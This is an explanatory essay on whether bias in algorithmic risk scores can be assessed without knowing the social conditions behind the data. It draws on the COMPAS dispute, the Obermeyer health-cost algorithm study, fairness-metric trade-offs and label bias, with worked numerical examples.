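# Whether algorithmic inferences can be analysed apart from the social conditions that produced them: evidence from studies of biased decision systems

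## The question and the terms it needs

Algorithmic risk scoring means using a computer program to estimate something an institution does not yet know about a person, such as how much care a patient will need next year or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Hospitals, welfare offices, tax agencies, courts and employers all use such scores. The programs base their estimates on past records, and many of the institutions that kept those records treated people unequally at the time. People disagree about whether anyone can judge the estimates without knowing about that unequal treatment, partly because they mean different things by "judge".

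Take two patients with diabetes, whose hospital uses a program to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Patients with high scores get extra help from a nurse. The first patient lives near a clinic and goes whenever she feels unwell. The second has a more serious case, but clinic staff have sent her away more than once and she now goes only when she has to. Her file ends up with about as many visits and bills as the first patient's, and the program gives both of them a score of 60 out of 100. A year later both have cost the hospital about the same amount, so the prediction was right, twice. The second patient is still the sicker of the two, and an analyst who had only the scores and the bills could not find that out. (These patients are fictional, but a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias of roughly this kind in a real health-risk algorithm.)

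### The parts of a decision system

The target is what the hospital wants to know, here a patient's need for care. Nobody records need directly, so the developers build the program to predict something that is recorded, next year's costs. This recorded outcome is the label, and because it stands in for a target that nobody can observe, it is a proxy label. The features are the facts the program uses to make its prediction, such as past visits, diagnoses and age. Training searches old cases, where both features and label are on file, for a rule that predicts the label from the features with as little error as possible. The rule is the model, and the number it produces for a new patient is her risk score. Finally, the hospital sets a threshold for deciding who gets the nurse. If the threshold is 65, neither of the two women does, which may be fine for the first but is a mistake for the second.

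*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) expresses the middle of this chain in symbols. A person's feature vector, σ, is the full list of what the system has on file about her, and p_σ is the fraction of people with that list who turn out to have the outcome in question. A risk assignment sorts people into bins according to σ and gives each bin a score, which a user can read as a probability. People who share a σ may differ in other ways, but the procedure cannot distinguish them. The two diabetic patients effectively share a σ, so even a more sophisticated model with the same features would give them the same score.

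COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a real system with the same parts. The company Northpointe developed it to predict reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the score mainly to decide whether to release or hold a person before trial. These details come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which explains the investigative newsroom ProPublica's own test of the system. Most of that test used a new arrest within two years as the label, which only partly captures the target, reoffending.

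A score also differs from the decision made with it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored scores in the middle of the range, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to fit the score. Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, cite two similar earlier findings. In one, judges rarely used a recidivism tool. In the other, child welfare workers followed a tool selectively and so produced less racial bias than tests of the tool alone had suggested. A judge can also add a bias that the score did not have.

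### Three versions of the separability claim

The separability claim is that one can tell whether an inference is biased without knowing the social conditions that produced its data. It has a weak version and two stronger ones, and much of the argument about it seems to arise because critics attack one version while defenders hold another.

According to the computation version, anyone who has the scores, labels and group memberships can work out a score's statistical properties without any social knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly take the values as given, "regardless of where they came from". This is hard to dispute, since two analysts with the same file will get the same error rates even if one of them knows nothing about the hospital. But someone has to make choices in compiling the file before the computation starts. ProPublica, for instance, used the sheriff's office's classification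 of each defendant's race, and matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, with errors in about 4 per cent of a sample.

The verdict version also claims that the properties determine whether the score is biased. To judge this, an analyst needs a reason to prioritise one property over another and a reason to trust the label. Chouldechova (2017) warns in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a statistical paper, that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

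The diagnosis version makes the strongest claim, that the same properties reveal where a bias came from and what would remove it. Suppose the hospital learns that one group of patients is sicker than another at the same score. The cause could be a clinic that turns people away, the use of costs as the label, or a feature that nobody collected. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a gap in a table of averages is compatible with any of them.

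Someone can accept the computation version and reject both of the others without contradiction.

### Technical and sociotechnical audits

An audit tests whether an algorithm behaves as it should. A technical audit uses only the system's inputs, outputs and recorded labels. A sociotechnical audit also examines how people made the data and how people and institutions use the output. An auditor who believes the diagnosis version of the separability claim has little need for a sociotechnical audit.

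Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the word "audit" to field studies of discrimination, in which volunteers of different races went through the process of looking for housing, often in partnership with community groups. In computing, they find, the word now covers almost any empirical study of an algorithm. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reports that audits are commonly perceived as predominantly technical. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, gathered 62 audits of public systems and set aside five studies of how a system was developed and put to use, on the ground that they did not substantially audit the algorithm. Although Bandy counts human judgement as part of an algorithmic system, a study of the system's history did not count as an audit.

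Technical audits are popular because they need little more than a data file. *Access Denied* (2025) describes parity metrics, which compare rates between groups, as only the first and least invasive step in an assessment, with deeper audits needing wider access. The "contextual audit" that Harvey and colleagues propose would include field observation of the people who operate a system, perhaps interviews with them, and a review of the research and design decisions behind it. They propose this partly because the correct answer against which an auditor checks a system is itself a choice. In their case study of motion-capture software that infers a person's skeleton, the length of a forearm depends on whether it means the length of a bone that nobody can see or the distance between two points on the skin.

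A hiring case illustrates what the narrower test can miss. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit followed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies through seven stages, from the employer's request to the handover of the shortlist. People aged 55 or over make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the data, so an error rate for them could not have been calculated. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools but, as Galdón-Clavell points out, does not require an examination of the process around the tool.

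### Selection rate, calibration and false positive rate

Most technical audits mainly calculate a few ratios, and one small table is enough to define them. In a hypothetical example, a welfare office uses a model to score 100 households in group A and 100 in group B for the chance that it has overpaid them. The model gives only two scores, 0.7 and 0.2, and the office flags every household with a 0.7. The office then checks all 200 households and records the results.

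| Households | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.7), overpaid | 42 | 28 |
| Flagged (score 0.7), not overpaid | 18 | 12 |
| Not flagged (score 0.2), overpaid | 8 | 12 |
| Not flagged (score 0.2), not overpaid | 32 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the office flags, whether or not the people flagged were overpaid. It is 60 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so group B's is 40/60, or 0.67. In hiring, where people want to be selected, practitioners often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, a benchmark that Galdón-Clavell traces to American federal guidelines of 1978.

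Calibration across groups means that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. Of the households with a score of 0.7, the office had overpaid 42 of 60 in group A and 28 of 40 in group B, or 70 per cent in each. At 0.2, the figures are 8 of 40 and 12 of 60, or 20 per cent in each. This score is therefore perfectly calibrated, and a caseworker who sees a 0.7 has no reason to ask which group the household belongs to. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) stresses that calibration is a property of the score alone, whatever decision anyone makes with it.

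The false positive rate is the share of households that were not overpaid but that the office flagged anyway. Group A has 50 households that were not overpaid, and the office flagged 18 of them (36 per cent). Group B has 60, and the office flagged 12 (20 per cent). The false negative rate is the share of overpaid households that the office missed. It missed 8 of 50 in group A (16 per cent) and 12 of 40 in group B (30 per cent). Both error rates depend on the threshold.

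A household in group A that has done nothing wrong is therefore nearly twice as likely to be checked as one in group B, even though the score that produces this difference is perfectly calibrated.

### Why the measures conflict

This happens because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group with the recorded outcome. The office had overpaid 50 per cent of households in group A and 40 per cent in group B. A flag is right 70 per cent of the time in both groups, so there are three false flags for every seven correct ones. Group A has more overpaid households and receives more correct flags. It therefore also receives more false flags, spread over a smaller number of households that were not overpaid.

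Chouldechova writes this as a formula. Let p be the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

For group A this gives 1 × 0.43 × 0.84 = 0.36, and for group B 0.67 × 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.20, as in the table. If PPV is equal across groups and p is not, then FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. (Equal PPV is what Chouldechova calls predictive parity. With only two scores it follows from calibration; with more scores the two can come apart.)

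The office could flag fewer of the households scoring 0.7 in group A, picking them at random, until only 10 of the group's 50 blameless households were flagged, which would match group B's 20 per cent. But it would then catch only about 23 of the 50 overpaid households and miss more than half, whereas it misses 30 per cent in group B. If it instead found a different model for group A, with exactly group B's two error rates, that model would produce 35 correct flags and 10 false ones. A flag would then be right 78 per cent of the time in group A and 70 per cent in group B, so flags would no longer be equally reliable in both groups.

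Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more general result, for any number of scores and with no threshold at all. In place of error rates they compare average scores. Let x be the average score of the households that the office did not overpay, and y the average score of those it did. Fairness in their sense requires x to be the same in both groups, and y as well. Calibration adds a constraint, because the scores in a calibrated group must add up to the number of overpaid households in it. (In group A, 60 households at 0.7 and 40 at 0.2 come to 50.) That gives one equation for each group:

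$$50x + 50y = 50 \quad \text{(group A)}, \qquad 60x + 40y = 40 \quad \text{(group B)}.$$

These are two straight lines. If the groups have different base rates, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every blameless household gets a score of 0 and every overpaid one a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide. The model in the table has neither perfect prediction nor equal base rates. Its averages are 0.38 and 0.62 in group A, and 0.30 and 0.55 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to a panel of human judges as well as to a computer.

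Neither argument depends on why the office recorded 50 overpayments in one group and 40 in the other. The office may have overpaid group A more often, or its investigators may have checked group A's files more carefully. The algebra is the same in both cases because it uses only the recorded rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers already had most of these measures before 2016 (calibration was a standard test in educational and psychological testing), but a dispute that year over COMPAS did much to start the present field, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) recounts. In May, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* that the software was biased against black defendants. Their analysis of error rates covered 7,214 people in Broward County. Among those with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as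 medium or high risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28.0 per cent of black defendants as low risk, against 47.7 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the score was fair because a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for either group. ProPublica's own counts support this fairly well, since 63 per cent of black defendants with such a rating had a new arrest, as did 59 per cent of white defendants. A conflict of this kind was unavoidable because the base rates in the data differed, at 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, as Chouldechova reports. *Machine Bias* and the company had used different measures, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the now common view that both were right. The company, since renamed Equivant, was still publishing defences of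 the instrument in 2024, according to CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*.

Either side could have computed the other's figures from the same file, so the dispute leaves the computation version of the separability claim intact. It weakens the verdict version considerably, because nothing in the file settles which measure should be used to judge the score. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. A defender of the verdict version could reply that someone only has to choose a measure once, on ethical grounds, and the rest can be calculated. That reply depends on a sound label. Both sides in 2016 checked the score against arrests, and Chouldechova cautions that the results may mislead if offenders in one group are more likely to be caught. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue more forcefully in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that if rearrest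 data magnify racial disparities, an error rate that treats rearrest as the truth has the same fault.

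## How the health-risk algorithm was taken apart

Neither side in the COMPAS dispute had a record of who had actually reoffended, so both had to check the score against arrests. Hospitals, by contrast, keep diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings as well as bills, so anyone with access to all of these can compare a score with something closer to what it is meant to measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which examined a commercial product that health systems across the United States use to choose patients for extra care. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes. Such access is unusual because companies usually keep these systems private, and researchers have to guess how they work from outside.

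### The programme and the patients

The extra care, which hospitals call high-risk care management, gives patients more attention from dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. It is expensive, so hospitals ration it, relying heavily on scores. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent her file to her primary care doctor, with some background from her records, and asked the doctor to consider whether she would benefit.

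Ideally the hospital would rank patients by that benefit, meaning how much better each would do with the programme than without it. This causal effect is hard to estimate for an individual patient, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Developers then use cost as a proxy for need. The score therefore depends on two substitutions. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether cost can stand in for need, but accepted that need can stand in for benefit.

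Their sample covered the primary care patients in risk-based insurance contracts at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified themselves as Black and 43,539 as White with no other race or ethnicity. Many appear in more than one year, so the data contain 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. Everyone had insurance, about 71 per cent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal scheme mainly for older people. The algorithm does not use race as an input, so to compare the two groups the researchers had to take patients' self-reported race from the hospital's records.

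### Equal scores, unequal health

For their main test they chose calibration across groups, which they write as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, W] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, B].$$

Y is some outcome, R is the risk score, W and B stand for White and Black patients, and E means an average. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that the fairness measures conflict, and preferred this one because it fits how the hospital uses the score. Two patients with the same score get the same offer, so they should need it about equally. But the equation works for any outcome, so it doesn't determine which one Y should be.

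The researchers first tested whether Black and White patients with the same risk score were equally healthy. They measured overall health by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, using the diagnoses in the hospital's electronic records. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, where enrolment becomes automatic, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3 per cent.

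A count of conditions treats mild and severe diabetes alike, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used clinical trials and long-term studies to calculate that gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for blood sugar. They also had to rule out a large effect of the programme on these readings, because the hospital gives places by score, and a programme that quickly improved health would have distorted the comparison.

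The blood results had to come from the hospital, since the algorithm runs on insurance claims. But diagnosis codes are among the algorithm's inputs, so an analyst at the company could probably have made a rough count of illnesses at each score without a hospital's help. The reason to make that count comes from the programme's purpose, which is to manage complex health needs, and could not have come from the claims.

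### The swap simulation

Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how much the health gap affects who gets a place in the programme. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile. In a simulation, the researchers compared a White patient above this threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent.

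The swaps involve no new model. They use patients' realised health, which a hospital does not have when it draws up its list, and they only move White patients out and Black patients in. The result is best read as a measure of the size of the health gap, expressed in places on the list. It also seems to be sensitive to details. In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, an undated set of slides, Mullainathan describes the same procedure with a rise from 17.7 to 36.1 per cent, and a gap in chronic illness at the threshold of 28 per cent where the published paper has 26.3. He does not explain the difference there. The Black share at least doubles in both versions, but the figure of 46.5 per cent should be treated as approximate.

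### Equal scores, equal costs

The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Testing whether the algorithm predicts cost equally well across racial groups requires only the scores, the bills and patients' race. The algorithm passes this test, which a technical audit would most naturally run because the algorithm predicts cost. When the study came out, Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that he hoped manufacturers would carry out "a basic set of audits, a parity of predictions" before using a product on patients. His results show that the findings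 of such an audit depend heavily on which outcome it checks, since a check of parity on cost would have cleared this product. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, a follow-up by Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), describes bias from a mismeasured proxy as harder to detect than the other kinds in the literature.

The two results are compatible because equally sick Black and White patients had different medical costs. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. Given such a gap, Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

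Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but this doesn't show that the hospital spent generously on them, because they were also sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. They had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94) and almost twice as many emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists and higher for emergency care and dialysis. That pattern looks like late treatment, though the study did not test this directly.

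### Why equally sick patients cost less

Obermeyer and colleagues relied entirely on other people's research to explain the spending gap. That research suggests two main routes. The first is poverty, since even insured patients may live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or a child for an appointment. The second is race itself, through discrimination or the doctor-patient relationship. Obermeyer and colleagues put most weight on a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care offered. They also cite research on doctors' differing beliefs about Black patients' tolerance of pain, and on Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Some studies trace that lower trust to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated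 for decades.

Nobody has divided the $1,801 between these routes. The nearest recent work, *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (Ou, He and colleagues, 2026), uses the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a national survey of US health care spending. It took about 20,000 adults from each of two years, 2009 and 2016, and estimated how far gaps in spending would shrink if groups had the same distribution of income, education and employment, or of insurance, health behaviour or health. Socioeconomic status and health contributed most to the gaps. Insurance also contributed, particularly for Hispanic people, but behaviour such as smoking and exercise had almost no effect. A gap remained after accounting for all these factors, especially in comparisons with White people. But these are gaps in total spending in a population that includes the uninsured,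 whereas the $1,801 is a difference between insured people who are equally ill. The results make the poverty route more plausible but don't show how much it contributed to the difference in this hospital.

This case bears on the diagnosis version of the separability claim. Once the researchers had the hospital's health data, they could trace the bias to the cost label without any social research, but they could not tell from the figures why the label was distorted. A hospital needs to know the cause if it wants its Black patients to get the care they are missing, though a developer who only wants a better label does not. The case against using cost as the label is the same whether the cause is a lack of buses or mistrust.

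### The experiment with three labels

Cost was an understandable choice of label. The programme is partly meant to save money, and expensive patients are a plausible place to look for savings. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies have built similar tools.

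In some settings, cost is close to the target. Medicare pays private health plans more for patients who are likely to cost more, so that plans don't lose money by accepting sick people. Even there, a study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that changes to the formula could reduce racial and ethnic disparities without disrupting the system, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025).

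Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that care management programmes do not lower costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing acute crises that end in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. This evidence suggested two other labels, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flare up in the year.

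The researchers trained three models, one for each label, on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. They trained all three in the same way and left race out of the features, as the manufacturer does. The table covers the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. It shows what share of all costs, avoidable costs and active conditions belonged to these patients, and what share of them were Black.

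| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but none does badly on the others. The largest difference in any of the three middle columns is 4.4 percentage points. The figure in the last column almost doubles from top to bottom. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies could switch from predicting total costs to predicting chronic conditions with little loss, since the share of avoidable costs in its top group would fall only from 18.7 to 18.2 per cent.

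An analyst with the hospital's data can calculate every number in this table, but she can't decide which row to use without a view of what the programme is for.

It is easy to mistake the 46.5 per cent from the swap simulation for the result of this change of label. The paper's abstract encourages the mistake, because the sentence with that figure comes directly before the one that blames the cost label. When the researchers actually trained a model on a health label, 26.7 per cent of its top group were Black, and the proper comparison for that is their own cost model's 14.1 per cent. A trained model has to predict next year's illnesses from last year's claims, while the swaps used the illnesses themselves. The abstract's wording invites another slip too. It gives 17.7 per cent as the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which sounds like a share of all Black patients,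 but the figure is the share of automatically identified patients who were Black. The foundation that funded the study keeps the simulation and the relabelling apart in its own summary, NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*

### What the doctors did with the score

For most patients above the 55th percentile, the score only prompts a doctor to consider enrolling them. Doctors know things about their patients that aren't in claims data, so they might have corrected the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the hospital's enrolment records for the programme to check whether they had.

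Enrolled patients made up 1.3 per cent of the sample, and 19.2 per cent of them were Black. The researchers compared this with other ways of filling the same number of places. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, at that band's actual enrolment rate, 18.3 per cent would have been Black. If it had taken the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, 26.9 per cent would have been. If it had ignored the original score, taking the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent, and taking those with the highest predicted costs 17.2 per cent.

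Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redress a small part of the bias. That may overstate the doctors' effect, because the study found no significant difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent (P = 0.83). The patients who enrolled also accounted for only 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions, whereas filling the same number of places by predicted health would have covered 7.6 per cent. These results do not reflect doctors' judgement alone, because enrolment also depended on which clinic patients attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous, which the simulations leave out.

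### The manufacturer's replication

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker. The company independently repeated the work on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tested a change together. They kept the sample, the features and the training process, but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 chronic conditions. This was a first experiment on the company's data, and the product itself had not yet changed. The reduction is also a little less impressive than it sounds, because the measure of bias counts chronic conditions, and a label based partly on predicted health should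 do well on it. Still, the change did not involve any new fairness technique. The editors of *Science*, where the study appeared, wrote in their summary that dropping cost as the proxy "eliminates the racial bias", which is an overstatement because 16 per cent of the excess remained.

The replication is perhaps the most interesting part of the study for the separability claim. The company measured the bias in its own national dataset. Hospital records were apparently not needed to show that something was wrong, although they were needed to show how severe the patients' diseases were. But someone had to suspect that the relationship between spending and illness might differ by race, and that suspicion came from decades of research on access to care.

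### Later reanalyses

The researchers could not publish patients' records, so they released a synthetic dataset with similar statistical patterns. Several reanalyses of the study have followed, and the most recent broadly confirms the label experiment. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two simple models that differ only in their label, one predicting cost and the other the number of conditions. Both use the original study's features, and the paper converts both models' outputs to numbers of conditions. Training on the number of conditions instead of cost narrowed the racial gap in prediction error by 0.47 of a condition (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.58).

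The same audit found a bias that the 2019 study had not looked for. The cost model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. This difference disappeared with the health label. The commercial score, after the same conversion, showed a difference of only 0.11, so the bias comes mostly from the reanalysts' own cost model. Still, the result shows that an audit finds bias only between the groups that someone has chosen to compare.

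Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) come closer to automating the diagnosis in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. Their method, AEquity, trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' data, and uses its learning curve to estimate how many examples it needs for each group. If this number differs a lot between the high-risk patients of two groups, the label may be selecting different kinds of people in each. With 1,024 patients, half of them Black, the difference was 0.47 on a logarithmic scale when the label was total costs, which means the network needed about 1.4 times as many examples for one group as for the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). The method therefore leads to the same choice of label as Obermeyer and colleagues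 made, using about 3 per cent of the data and no direct measure of need.

This is decent evidence for the diagnosis version of the claim, with two reservations. AEquity ranks labels from a list it is given, and here the list came from the 2019 study, whose choice of labels relied on knowledge of what care management does. The method also assumes that high-risk Black and White patients should look alike under a good label, which is reasonable for a count of chronic illnesses but would mislead if a disease took a different form in one of the groups.

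A developer can also reduce the bias while keeping the cost label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, trained two models on the released data to predict future cost. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used 128, all about current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs, but this seems to be partly because both reflect who gets treatment. The larger model would normally look better if judged on cost alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could see that it was worse because the dataset contains health outcomes, and they point out that developers seldom have the true outcome to check against.

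### The limits of the study

All the patient-level results come from one hospital. The company's replication partly addresses this limitation, and so does *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, a short 2019 paper. The paper reports racial bias in the health indicators of a nationally representative survey, and finds that models trained on the survey to predict high spending reproduce this bias. The mechanism therefore does not seem to be limited to one hospital or vendor, although the exact figures may be.

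Everyone in the main sample and in the company's data had insurance. People without insurance are likely to put off treatment more often, so the gap between illness and cost could well be wider among them, but neither dataset can be used to check this. The racial categories are also broad. Anyone who identified as Black was counted as Black, whatever other race or ethnicity they reported, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out studying combined racial and ethnic identities.

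The programme may also change the relation between illness and cost. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) classifies patients in the released data by cost (high or low) and by number of chronic conditions (many or few), and counts how often the two disagree. In the whole population, 37 per cent of patients with few conditions had high costs, and 38 per cent of patients with many conditions had low costs. Among the 452 patients in the programme, the figures were 64 and 13 per cent. Closer supervision probably produces more appointments and more bills for the same illnesses, but the hospital did not assign places at random, so other differences between the patients could be responsible. The original study's main result probably still holds, because too few patients were in the programme to change the averages much, and the researchers had checked whether its effect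 differed by race and found no difference. The problem would be more serious for a developer who retrained the model on patients already in the programme.

The most serious limit is that the measure of health counts only chronic conditions a doctor has diagnosed, and doctors can diagnose only the patients they see. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the problem with a national survey that gave every participant a blood test for diabetes. The paper's model predicts doctors' diagnoses from age, race and body mass index. When people with a positive blood test also count as diabetic, the model's scores are miscalibrated for each racial group, even though race is one of its inputs.

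*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares two models that each select a tenth of a population for diabetes testing, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on laboratory results. Among non-white participants, 2.6 per cent had blood sugar in the diabetic range but no recorded diagnosis, compared with 0.7 per cent of white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32 per cent of these undiagnosed non-white people, while the model trained on laboratory results found 89 per cent. The second model found more largely because it selected 74 per cent of non-white participants without a diagnosis, compared with 26 per cent for the first. Only about 3 per cent of those it selected from this group had blood sugar in the diabetic range. Better labels can find patients whom the records miss, but someone has to decide whether that much extra testing is worthwhile.

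The hospital's Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so they were plausibly also more likely to go undiagnosed. If they were, the recorded gap of 4.8 to 3.8 conditions understates the real one. A model trained to predict diagnosed conditions would then keep part of the bias it was supposed to remove, and an audit that used the same diagnoses would not detect it. The biomarkers offer some protection because a blood test measures the body directly, but the hospital's records contain results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test.

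Finally, the study measures how sick patients are, but the sickest patients may not be the ones the programme can help most. Some may be past the point at which a nurse and extra appointments make much difference, while someone with two badly managed conditions could gain a lot. If so, a perfectly accurate health score would still send some of the places to the wrong people, and possibly more of them in one racial group than in the other. The claims and the hospital's records cannot show how often this happens, because they contain each patient's outcome either with the programme or without it, never both. To find out, a hospital would have to offer places at random among patients with similar needs and compare how those who were offered a place fared with those who were not.

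## How the outcome chosen for prediction carries unequal treatment into a score

The hospital's score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, yet Black patients were sicker at the same score. Both can be true because cost understated Black patients' health needs more than White patients'. The same problem can arise outside health care, whenever a score's label understates the target more for one group than for another. Researchers call this label bias.

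### The algebra of a biased label

Suppose every patient has a true need for care next year, N, measured in dollars. In group A, the health system delivers a dollar of care for each dollar of need. In group B it delivers only 80 cents, perhaps because the clinics are further away or because doctors take complaints less seriously. Recorded cost, C, is then need multiplied by the group's spending rate, s:

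$$C = s_g N, \qquad s_A = 1, \quad s_B = 0.8.$$

Now take a score that is calibrated for cost in both groups, so that patients with a score of r go on to cost r dollars on average. Average cost at a given score is the spending rate times average need at that score. Dividing by the rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N \mid R = r, g] = \frac{r}{s_g}.$$

At a score of 10,000, patients in group A need $10,000 of care on average and patients in group B need $12,500. Group B's average need is 25 per cent higher at every score, because dividing by 0.8 is the same as multiplying by 1.25. If the model predicts cost perfectly and the hospital enrols everyone with a score of at least 10,000, it will accept a patient from group A who needs $10,500 of care and reject one from group B who needs $12,000.

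Real spending gaps vary, but the argument doesn't depend on a constant rate. A patient's shortfall is her need minus her recorded cost. Among patients with a score of r, average need is r plus their average shortfall. The two groups are therefore equally needy at that score only if their average shortfalls match. The hospital's bills don't show the shortfalls, because a group with low bills may be healthy or may be sick and underserved.

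*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates this effect. As the bias in the label increased, the predictor stayed calibrated against the biased label for the group examined but became less calibrated against the true label.

### Why accuracy and leaving out race do not help

The formula for average need has no term for accuracy, so a crude model and a perfect one leave the same 25 per cent gap, provided both are calibrated for cost. If two patients each need $10,000 of care, but the health system spends $10,000 on one and $8,000 on the other, the perfect model scores them 10,000 and 8,000. More data and better algorithms do not close the gap, because they bring the score closer to cost, which already reflects the unequal treatment.

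Leaving race out of the features usually doesn't help either. Suppose a model's only feature is last year's cost, and patients' needs don't change from year to year. Two patients who each cost $8,000 last year will both get a score of 8,000, even though one needs $8,000 of care and the other needs $10,000. The model isn't given their group, but last year's cost already reflects the spending rate.

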